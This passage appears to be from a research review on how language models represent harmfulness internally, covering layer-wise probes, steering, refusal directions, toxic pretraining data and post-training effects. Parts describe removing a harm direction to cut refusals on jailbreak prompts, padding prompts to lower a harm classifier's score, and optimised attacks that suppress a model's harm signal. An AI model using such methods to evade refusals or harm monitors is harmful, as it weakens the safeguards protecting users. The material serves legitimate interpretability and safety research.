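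### Where in the network the signal lies

Models could also represent harmfulness differently at different layers. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) traced it through four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. At each layer, they fitted a separate direction using a difference of means corrected for features that vary together, then computed the cosine between that direction and a prompt's last-token activation.

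In Llama, the cosine for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8 of 32, then rose steadily to about 0.4 or higher by the last layers. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero or fluctuated. The other models showed the same pattern. Mohammad and Bayazıt interpret this as a sign that the model identifies a prompt's intent gradually, with early layers handling surface form and later ones meaning.

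A probe can still detect harmfulness when the cosine is low. A low cosine means that only a small part of the activation lies along the direction, but that part can differ consistently between harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier that used only the first ten layers reached an average F1 of 80 to 83 on three of the models, compared with 84 to 88 for one that used the last third of the layers.

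Much of the early signal may be superficial, because a classifier that used random directions at all layers scored 77 to 80. Some broad difference, such as length, must affect many directions, as with Llorente-Saguer's prompts. Only the few points above the random-direction score are evidence of a specific harm signal in the early layers.

The signal appears at different depths for different kinds of harm. The table shows the average first layer at which the cosine passed a fixed threshold.

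| Kind of prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Violence | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Direct harmful request | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 |

The order is the same in both models, which is further evidence that harm has distinct parts. But it is odd that jailbreaks come first, because they disguise what the user wants and direct requests don't. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that the intent of a jailbreak becomes clear gradually, which produces a steady rise. This confuses the order of words in a prompt with the order of layers in a network, since the last token can draw on all the earlier words from the first layer. A likelier explanation is that jailbreaks have a recognisable form, such as long role-play instructions, which early layers can represent.

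Intervening on the model gives better evidence about which layers matter. Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the harm direction at one layer while Llama responded to jailbreak prompts that it would normally refuse. Removing it at the layer where the cosine rose fastest, usually between layers 14 and 18, cut the refusal rate from 94.5% to 61%. When they removed it at layer 4 or 30, the rate fell only to 88% or 89%. OLMo 2 gave similar results. Removing a random direction from the middle layers would have been a useful control, because those layers may be more sensitive to any change.

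The 55 probes for Llama also worked best around the middle of the network. Their five best layers on new datasets were 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24.

### How much noise a probe withstands

Two probes can be equally accurate when one of them is much closer to failing. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure this with critical noise, the smallest amount of random noise that makes a probe fail. The procedure is to train the probe on clean activations, add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the test activations, and increase σ until accuracy falls below 0.6:

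σ* = the smallest σ tested for which accuracy < 0.6.

Critical noise can change while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy counts only which side of the boundary an example is on. Suppose every example is on the correct side at a distance d. With noise of standard deviation σ, accuracy is Φ(d/σ), which falls to 0.6 when σ is about 4d. If training doubles d, critical noise doubles too, but accuracy on clean activations stays at 1. Critical noise can also increase when a model encodes the same information in several places.

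Reblitz-Richardson measured it on OLMo 2 1B with the single-word moral pairs described earlier. The table gives averages over all 16 layers, then over the early and late layers separately.

| Step | Accuracy | Critical noise | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44 |
| 20,000 | 0.95 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22 |
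| 36,000 | 0.95 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10 |

Accuracy hardly changed after step 4,000, but critical noise later fell by about three quarters. The representation may therefore have kept changing long after accuracy levelled off, and become more fragile. Late layers seemed far more robust than early ones.

Reblitz-Richardson then found that activation size explains most of both patterns. Multiplying every activation by ten would multiply d, and therefore critical noise, by ten without changing what the model represents. The typical size of OLMo 2 1B's activation values grows about eightfold with depth, from 0.13 in the early layers to about 1 in the late ones, so the same noise disturbs an early layer much more.

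To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations at each layer and checkpoint to the same typical size and trained new probes. Critical noise then barely changed, from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. The ratio between late and early layers, which had reached almost 15, stayed between 1.8 and 3.1. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat the remaining gap as a real difference in robustness either, because layers also differ in how their activations are spread across directions.

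The corrected curve is flat while the raw one falls, which suggests that the activations shrank during this period. Maruyama and Pace saw something similar in OLMo 3 7B, where the average harmful and harmless activations shrank for much of training after an early spike.

Critical noise is still useful for comparing models at the same layer when their activations are of similar size. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint further on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and, as a control, writing by Darwin. All three copies had a best-layer accuracy between 0.74 and 0.75, but the copy trained on repeated statements had the lowest critical noise.

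Its activations were also about 10% smaller, so this result needed correcting too. After rescaling and a more exact calculation, its critical noise was 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The correction removed about two thirds of the gap between the repeated statements and the tales, and the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap is 0.01 to 0.91. The effect is probably real but much smaller than it first appeared.

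Random noise is also a poor test of robustness to attack. Adding noise of size σ to each of an activation's 2,048 numbers moves the activation a total distance of about 45σ. At a critical noise of 4d, that distance is about 180d. An attacker who knew the probe's direction and could change the activation directly would need to move it only slightly more than d.

Attackers normally control the text but not the activations, so altered prompts are a more realistic test. When Mohammad and Bayazıt added 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts, their classifier's F1 on Llama fell from 86.3 to 81.5. For a version that used the highest cosine similarity at any layer, F1 fell less, from 85.9 to 83.8. The added text wasn't designed to fool either classifier, so a deliberate attack could lower F1 further.

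## Do models recognise harm before they act on it?

Models usually recognise harm before they act on it. Probes can read information about harm from models that seldom refuse harmful requests, and assistants sometimes comply with requests that their activations represent as harmful. The size of the gap between recognising and acting depends on whether "acting" means that changing the representation (steering) changes the output, or that the model refuses harmful requests. Steering seems to start working later in pretraining than probes do, but most of the evidence concerns emotions and truth rather than harm. Reliable refusal comes with post-training, although some base models already refuse about half of harmful requests.

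### When steering starts to work

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered checkpoints of Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter model, taken every 15,000 training steps. Base models are hard to test this way. One replied to an insult by promoting a New Zealand band's new track. The researchers therefore briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue before testing it.

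They then tried to steer the checkpoints towards six emotions:

1. **Find a direction.** They paired short scenarios, such as someone cutting in line (anger) and an unexpected compliment (happiness), and subtracted one last-token activation from the other. The direction was the line along which these differences varied most.
2. **Steer.** They added the direction to the activations in the top ten layers while the model replied to a prompt.
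3. **Rate the reply.** ChatGPT scored how strongly the reply expressed the emotion.

Steering towards anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and steering towards them was still weak when training ended.

Before about 48% of training, activations barely aligned with the anger direction. By this measure, steering began to work at most a fifth of training after the first signs of a representation. The lag was even shorter on four tests of reasoning and reading, where the direction came from the difference between correct and incorrect answers. The table shows when in training alignment jumped most between neighbouring layers, which She and colleagues treat as a sign that a concept is easy to extract, and when steering began to improve accuracy.

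| Test | Largest jump in alignment | Steering helps |
|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 63% | 65% |
| RACE | 93% | 90% |
| ARC Challenge | 99% | 99% |
| ARC Easy | 100% | 98% |

Steering and separability appear at almost the same point in training when She and colleagues measure both. There is a larger gap between their dates and those from fitted probes, which separated toxic from benign statements early in Amber's pretraining. Differences between the concepts tested may explain some of this gap, and so may the steering method. The researchers added a vector of the same length at every checkpoint, but activations can grow or shrink during training, so a vector of that length may be too weak at one checkpoint and strong enough at another. A lack of writing ability is a less likely cause, since the checkpoints could express anger when prompted before steering could produce it.

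None of these experiments steered harmfulness. The closest concept was refusal, for which She and colleagues report alignment scores but no steering.

### Early directions in a finished model

Maruyama and Pace steered with harmfulness directions only in the finished assistant. They took directions from six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and added them to the assistant's activations at several strengths, with positive values pushing towards harmfulness and negative values away from it. Half of the test prompts were harmful and half were harmless questions from Alpaca. Without steering, the assistant refused about 31% of all the prompts. If it refused no harmless questions, it refused about 62% of the harmful prompts.

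Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to break the assistant's output, and rescaling them to suit the size of the activations didn't make them control refusal reliably. From about step 100,000, roughly 7% of the way through the first stage of pretraining, directions modestly changed the refusal rate in the expected way. There were only six checkpoints, so this could have begun well before then. Directions from post-training checkpoints had strong effects even at low strengths.

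Positive steering sometimes made the assistant refuse almost everything, while negative steering reduced refusals only a little. Maruyama and Pace take this as a sign that harmfulness is only one input to refusal. They also warn that the refusal rate is a proxy for harmfulness. An assistant is about to refuse most of the harmful prompts, so a direction that contrasts them with harmless prompts will also partly represent refusal. That could explain much of the post-training directions' advantage, even if the representation of harm itself hardly improved.

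In the experiment mentioned earlier, Qian and colleagues got a much better result from directions taken halfway through pretraining. The table compares these directions with ones from AmberChat, the chat model they steered.

| Direction | Measure | No steering | Halfway checkpoint | AmberChat's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truthful answers | 39.3% | 73.2% | 69.8% |
| Truth | Toxic output | 9.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
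| Stereotypes | Score on a stereotype test | 53.8% | 58.0% | 58.3% |

A toxicity direction from pretraining also roughly halved the rate of toxic output, with little loss of fluency. But the truth direction reduced toxic output even more, so a fall in toxicity is weak evidence that a direction represents toxicity in particular.

The two studies may have reached different conclusions about pretraining directions because they measured different behaviours. A base model's training data already includes plenty of true, false and toxic text, so its directions can cover most of what changes the truthfulness and toxicity of outputs. Refusal in an assistant depends much more on post-training, and a direction from the base model would miss whatever post-training added.

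The same direction can also affect an early checkpoint and the finished assistant differently. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that in the open model Apertus 8B, vectors for character traits, including "evil", became effective early in pretraining and remained effective. But evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, whereas most of those for impoliteness and sycophancy still worked.

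### Classifiers on models without safety training

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that probes detect malicious requests about as well in base models as in chat models, which suggests that models can recognise harm before safety training. Their paper, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, covers five model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took malicious requests from AdvBench and two similar collections, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write normal ones. A linear classifier and a small neural network, each fitted to last-token activations, both exceeded 95% accuracy after the first few layers.

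Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining. To test simpler explanations, they classified the last token's vector before the first layer, where accuracy was close to guessing. But that vector contains information about only one token. After the first layer, once attention had mixed in earlier words, accuracy was already nearly 80%. From that point on, a classifier could have relied on vocabulary or style, especially since the malicious and normal requests had different authors. The result does show that a classifier can separate these prompts using the vectors of a model without safety training. The moral pairs described earlier are better evidence that pretraining teaches something beyond vocabulary.

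A second experiment shows a difference between base and chat models. Zhou and colleagues applied the model's final output step to activations from the middle layers, which shows the words the model would be most likely to output if processing stopped there. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, malicious requests produced words with a negative emotional tone around layers 16 to 24, and normal requests produced positive ones. The base model produced words like "answer" for both. Safety training therefore seems to link information already in the model to the start of its response.

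The strength of that connection may also matter for safety. Across seven chat models, those whose middle layers more consistently favoured the same words complied with fewer jailbreaks (correlation −0.81). Seven models are too few to settle the question, and they differ in many other ways.

### Base models that refuse

Base models refuse some harmful instructions. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) reports tests of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful instructions, counting replies as refusals if they opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and their chat versions refused 90%.

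Some of these refusals may come from assistants' answers in the pretraining data. Qwen and Gemma were trained after the release of ChatGPT, whose replies are now common on the web, and Qwen's developers added instruction data to the pretraining of a later version. LLaMA 1 was trained on older text, yet it also refused about half of the instructions. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its chat version, and it often replied that it didn't know how to do what the user asked. People online say the same about all sorts of requests, so a model can give this reply without recognising harm. A base model's refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that it recognises harm unless we also know how often it refuses harmless requests.

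It is also hard to say what a base model does unprompted, because it continues whatever text it gets. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, though many of the refusals again gave incompetence as the reason. A base model predicts what the character in the text would say, so it may represent a request as harmful and still answer helpfully if the character would.

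Steering gives more direct evidence that base models can act on such a representation. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and added it to the base models' activations. The models then refused more than 88% of harmful requests, and steering could make them refuse harmless ones too. The direction worked whether it came from the base model or the chat model. So by the end of pretraining, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests can change a base model's behaviour, at least in these model families.

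In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), by contrast, the OLMo base model seldom refused, while all four later checkpoints refused nearly all of a set of AdvBench prompts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked for an early version of the refusal direction in OLMo 3 7B. The base model's closest equivalent was a weak precursor. Its cosine similarity with the assistant's refusal direction was 0.155, about twice what a suitably matched random direction would reach. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor became more stable but came no closer to the final direction.

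The moral directions in the same model settled far sooner. By step 1,000, their cosine similarity with the directions at the end of pretraining was already 0.869. This doesn't show how well the model understood morality at that point, because a stable direction can still mostly reflect vocabulary. But it suggests that OLMo acquired most of its refusal mechanism during post-training, long after it had begun to represent moral content.

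### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Once a model has learned to refuse, a probe for harmfulness may only be detecting that the model is about to refuse. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

The researchers compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat models add a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. When they left out those tokens, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens.

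At each position, the researchers computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal always coincide in these two groups, so comparing the groups can't separate them. They can be separated using the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The table shows which group's average the mistakes were closer to.

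| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Refused a harmless request | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations clustered by harmfulness at the end of the request and, a few tokens later, by what the model was going to do. In Llama 2, the directions at the two positions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

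Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering couldn't distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore used the test described earlier, in which the model answers "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a request could cause harm. Adding a direction that represents harmfulness should push the answer for a harmless request, such as one to make a cake, towards "Certainly", while adding one that only promotes refusing words should push it towards "No". The results fitted this prediction. For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

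In an online discussion of the results, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that their refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by directly eliciting words that models use to refuse. The objection affects how to interpret the refusal direction, but it doesn't undermine the effect found for the harmfulness direction.

The separation between harmfulness and refusal helps explain some jailbreaks. For certain jailbreak prompts, activations showed strong signs of harmfulness but weak signs of refusal. A classifier based on the harmfulness groups correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get Qwen2 to comply, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. Studies of assistants that have lost their refusals also support this separation, since their internal signal of harm largely survives.

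Two later results call for caution. First, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harm directions at the end of the request for 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the scores were explained by which token came last. In that dataset, 84% of harmful requests ended in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. If Zhao and colleagues' data had a similar imbalance, harmful requests would be grouped together whether or not the model had complied, even if it did not represent harm. Their steering result is harder to explain this way, because a direction that only encoded a prompt's final punctuation should not make a model say that a cake could cause harm.

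The causal evidence from steering is stronger for some models than for others. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the size of the intervention and included random directions. In that test, the answers moved slightly towards "safe".

According to *HARC* (2026), the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and diverge most in the late layers, with a similar pattern in other model families. A probe on a middle layer may therefore pick up a good deal of both.

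### Is the readable signal one that the model uses?

Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read. Causal experiments can test whether they do, and so far have found that models use only part of what probes detect.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

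They then removed small sets of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so their larger effect is unsurprising. The more useful comparison, between 6% and 1%, shows that even features that rank highly only for the probe have some effect on the model. But a feature's weight in the probe is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

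Likewise, a model's activations can indicate that a prompt is harmful even when the model goes on to answer it. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16 of a model. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the activations indicated danger by layer 20, but the model still gave a harmful answer. In some cases, running or skipping a single later layer determined whether the model refused.

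To measure how much refusal depends on harmfulness, Reblitz-Richardson ran models on pairs of similar requests and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying only the part of the difference along the harmfulness direction reproduced about 33% of the full difference's effect on an internal refusal score in OLMo 3 7B, 38% in Qwen2.5 7B and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random directions had almost no effect in OLMo 3, so the model does use the harm signal, but its refusal score depends mostly on other parts of the activations.

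Moral content beyond harm mattered less for refusal in OLMo 3. Copying 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the movement in the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the movement in refusal, though with 42 pairs of requests, this difference is uncertain. OLMo 3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a test of harmful intent, as Reblitz-Richardson would expect if its refusals depend on surface signs of harm. In Llama 3.1, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the movement in refusal, so the narrow link between moral content and refusal in OLMo 3 isn't universal.

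The claim that models recognise more harm than they act on also faces a practical objection. A probe may catch more harmful requests than the model refuses simply because it flags more requests overall, including harmless ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 ways of reading harm from 15 open models at equal false-alarm rates. Readings that were independent of the model's decision caught no more reworded harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did. A classifier using sentence embeddings, general-purpose vectors for the meaning of a text, matched these readings when trained on the same examples.

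The success of sentence embeddings suggests that the part of the signal unrelated to refusal may be little more than ordinary information about what a request means. It doesn't show that the 15 models lack a representation of harm, because sentence embeddings also come from pretrained networks. Some readings caught more harmful prompts than refusal alone, but all of them were tied to the model's decision. They worked by detecting near-refusals, where the model leaned towards declining and then complied.

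## How do training data and post-training change the representation?

Models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, can differ in how easily a probe detects harmfulness from their internal representations. The choice of pretraining text has made a small difference where researchers have measured it. Post-training makes a larger difference, especially on prompts unlike those the probe was trained on, and it seems mostly to make existing information easier to read. After post-training, a probe fitted on the base model usually still ranks prompts well by harmfulness, although its threshold may need changing.

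### Toxic text in pretraining

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data. To test how this affects the representation of toxicity, Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) pretrained several copies of OLMo 1B. Every copy got the same 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language, in proportions from 0% to 25%.

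They measured readability in the model's attention heads. Each attention step has several heads, which independently bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers fitted a separate linear probe to the last-token output of each of the model's 384 heads. The probes classified 8,960 ToxiGen statements as toxic or benign, with a fifth held out for testing.

Average accuracy was higher in the model with 25% toxic data than in the model with none (p = 0.0002). The difference was about 1, presumably in percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The toxic data also produced more heads with unusually high accuracy.

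The p-value probably overstates the evidence. It comes from comparing the heads of two models, and heads in the same model aren't independent, so it is weak evidence of how another pair of models would differ. The model with toxic data also trained on about 28% more text in total. OLMo 2 7B was still improving quickly at around 20 billion tokens, so the extra text could explain part of such a small gain. Li and colleagues compared general knowledge at equal token counts but report no such comparison for the probes.

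They also fitted toxicity probes to online comments and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's best probe direction. About 6 of the 50 were toxic for the model trained without 4chan posts, and about 11 for the model trained with them. The difference could mean that the model trained on 4chan has a better concept of toxicity, or just that it is more familiar with insults.

### Why a rare concept might be harder to read

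Li and colleagues propose that filtering makes toxicity overlap with other concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i·v_j| over all j ≠ i.

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1, so entanglement is the largest cosine between them, ignoring its sign. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement must be at least

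√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

A test of the idea used a tiny transformer with four-number activations and 12 concepts, each a repeating sequence of symbols. The formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43 for this setup. Sequences that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. As they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the level of the others, about 0.8.

Entanglement was not measured in the 1B models, so the closest evidence comes from steering them away from toxicity. If the toxicity direction overlaps less with other concepts, steering along it should do less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. The table shows the toxicity of outputs on ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

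| Steering | Toxicity, no toxic data | Loss | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weak steering made the model trained with toxic data less toxic than strong steering made the model trained without it, and raised the loss much less. This is expected if the entanglement explanation is right. But strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model trained with toxic data and by only 0.28 in the other, so the same nominal strength may simply push the first model further.

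Steered outputs were least toxic when 10% of the training data was toxic. With more toxic data, they became more toxic again, but stayed less toxic than those of the steered model trained without 4chan posts. The researchers compared probes only at 0% and 25%, so we can't tell whether how well probes could detect toxicity also peaked.

### When safety material enters pretraining

Another option is to keep harmful topics in the data but present them differently. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They rewrote harmful web text so that it explained the dangers, and turned the worst of it into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, they also inserted a tag at random positions in harmful text to mark it as potentially unsafe.

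The researchers added this material to the training data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the model trained only on safe text. The researchers then fitted linear probes to distinguish web texts that GPT-4o-mini had rated safe from those it had rated unsafe.

The earlier the material entered training, the better the probes separated the two groups. The effect was slight without the tags and clearer with them. It appeared at the first, middle and last layers of both base and instruction-tuned models.

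The tags make the larger effect less surprising. A model that learns to predict a harm tag learns to classify harm, and its last layer feeds directly into that prediction, so a probe on that layer may recover much of what the model uses to predict the tag. The runs without tags are better evidence about ordinary pretraining.

Models that start training on safety material earlier also get more of it. Sam and colleagues argue that timing matters apart from quantity, because the models trained on the most safety material weren't consistently the safest. That is a reasonable argument about behaviour, but probe accuracy did rise with the amount of safety material, so quantity alone could explain the probe result.

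### Does a more readable model behave better?

Models with a more readable representation didn't always behave more safely. When Sam and colleagues used ordinary sampling to generate text from the base models, the safest were those first given safety material 20% or 60% of the way through training, and the least safe were those trained only on safe text. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the models given safety material from the 20% point were the safest.

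The safety ranking changed with a search method called SafeBeam, which generates several continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the harm tag. With SafeBeam, the models trained on the safety material from the beginning were the safest.

This is compatible with the steering results from OLMo 1B, where the model with the more readable toxicity signal ended up less toxic. Steering and SafeBeam both rely directly on the model's signal of toxicity or harm, so a clearer signal should make them work better, but ordinary sampling doesn't have to use that signal. Without steering, the OLMo model trained on 10% toxic data was also more toxic than the one trained on none.

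One result doesn't fit this explanation. When the researchers attacked each model with text optimised to make it comply, SafeBeam defended models that started at 20% or 60% better than those that started at the beginning. A clear harm signal may not help much if an attacker can suppress it.

In both studies, models trained on data filtered to exclude all harmful material had less readable representations and did worse on at least some safety tests. Neither result supports adding toxic text without further safety measures, since toxic data made the model worse when no such measures were used.

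### What post-training adds

Post-training has a much larger measured effect. For the monitor that Chrabąszcz and colleagues built, mean F1 on OLMo 2 7B rose from 80.0 on the base model to 90.2 on the final assistant. This gain is about as large as the monitor's gain over all of pretraining after the first 26 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised mean F1 to 89.6, and the later stages added 0.6.

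A moved threshold can't explain this gain in F1, because it would reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other, and here both became rarer. The version of HarmBench in these tests contains only harmful prompts, so its F1 scores depend only on the share the monitor caught, which rose from 87% to 97%. The false alarm rate on seven collections of harmless prompts fell from 5.5% to 0.8%.

The monitor was trained on WildGuardMix, which also supplied one of the eight test sets. The table compares F1 on that test set with the average F1 over the other seven.

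| Model | WildGuardMix, base | WildGuardMix, assistant | Other seven, base | Other seven, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 84.7 | 88.5 | 79.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.6 | 88.0 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.4 | 87.6 | 76.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.3 | 86.2 | 81.3 | 85.9 |

In every model family, post-training helped more on prompt collections the monitor had not been trained on. On XSTest, it raised Mistral's F1 from 71.4 to 96.1. A base model seems to contain enough information to separate harmful from harmless prompts when they resemble the monitor's training data, but a boundary fitted to that data works less well on other prompts.

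Developers train assistants to answer harmless questions that sound alarming and to refuse their harmful counterparts, which probably contributes to the improvement on XSTest. The fine-tuning data may also include safety datasets that resemble the test sets, so some of the gain could be specific to the kinds of prompts that safety researchers write.

Other measurements show smaller changes. In the small models that Llorente-Saguer studied, AUROC for the best direction differed by at most 0.013 between the base, assistant and refusals-removed versions within a family. The prompts were easy for the base models too, which left little room for improvement.

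### New knowledge or easier reading?

Post-training could teach a model more about harm, or make its existing representation of harm easier for a probe to find. The best evidence on this question is about truth rather than harm. Wu and Wei fitted last-token probes to true and false statements in OLMo 3 before and after post-training, using the same prompt format. The ranges cover the different stages of post-training.

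| Model | Labels | Probe error, base | Probe error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | about 0.096 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | about 0.062 |

With a million labels, the supervised fine-tuned, preference-tuned and final models had errors within 0.002 of each other, so the gain was already present after supervised fine-tuning. With 1,000 labels, preference tuning lowered the error slightly further in the 7B model but not in the 32B model.

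This pattern probably arises because fine-tuning makes information the model already has easier to read out, not because it adds new knowledge. Fine-tuning on example answers is unlikely to teach a model many facts about birthplaces or record labels. The gain from fine-tuning was also several times larger with 1,000 labeled examples than with a million. If the base model lacked the information, more labeled examples shouldn't have closed so much of the gap between it and the fine-tuned model.

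The effect is stronger in Qwen2.5. Wu and Wei fitted the label law for last-token probes to seven base models and their seven assistants. The constant B, which sets how many labels a probe needs, was 281 for the base models and 16 for the assistants. At any model size, a probe on the assistant therefore needs roughly a seventeenth as many labels to get halfway from guessing to its error floor. The exact ratio is uncertain because the fitted curves also differ slightly in shape.

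A small gain remains even with a million labels, and some of it may come from a change in which tokens carry the information. With 10,000 labels, a probe on base Qwen2.5 models that learned to weight the last 64 tokens had an error 0.025 to 0.046 lower than a last-token probe. Replacing the linear last-token probe with a small neural network hardly changed the AUROC. The base models seem to hold useful information at other tokens, and post-training may bring more of it to the last one, where an assistant starts its answer.

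Harm could differ from truth in this respect. Safety training includes many examples of what developers consider harmful, so it could teach a model new distinctions as well as make existing ones easier to read. Repeating the experiment on the General harm pairs would help separate these two effects.

### How far the harm direction turns

A probe fitted on a base model might stop working if post-training rearranges the model's activations. Llorente-Saguer measured the angle between the difference-of-means directions of base models and assistants, then applied the base model's direction, unchanged, to the assistant. The numbers in brackets are changes relative to the assistant's own direction.

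| Family | Angle | AUROC of the base direction | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 (+0.001) | 81.5% (−0.6 points) |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 (−0.002) | 59.7% (−4.6 points) |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.978 (−0.010) | 75.4% (−7.3 points) |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.922 (−0.057) | 17.5% (−57.6 points) |

In three of the families, the base direction worked almost as well as a new one. In Gemma 3, its AUROC still looks respectable, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it would miss more than four fifths of the harmful prompts. Harmfulness could still be detected in the Gemma 3 assistant, whose own direction had an AUROC of 0.979, but the base direction no longer matched that direction.

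Even in Gemma 3, the old probe did better than the angle suggests. If harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds of equal size, a direction that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the gap between them. An AUROC of 0.979 corresponds to a gap of 2.88 standard deviations. At 73°, 29% of that gap would remain, or 0.84 standard deviations, giving an AUROC of 0.72. The observed AUROC of 0.922 corresponds to a gap of 2.01 standard deviations, or 70% of the original.

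Post-training can turn the harmfulness direction without making a probe less accurate if it adds a new difference between harmful and harmless prompts and keeps the old one. Suppose the average activations for the two kinds of prompt differ by (2, 0) in the base model and by (2, 1.2) in the assistant. The direction has turned by 31°, but a probe that reads only the first coordinate still measures a gap of 2.

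### Probes on distilled and chat models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* extends this test to larger models and to distillation, in which developers fine-tune a base model on text from a stronger one. Tsatsos applied the probes fitted on four base models to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 samples curated with its model R1.

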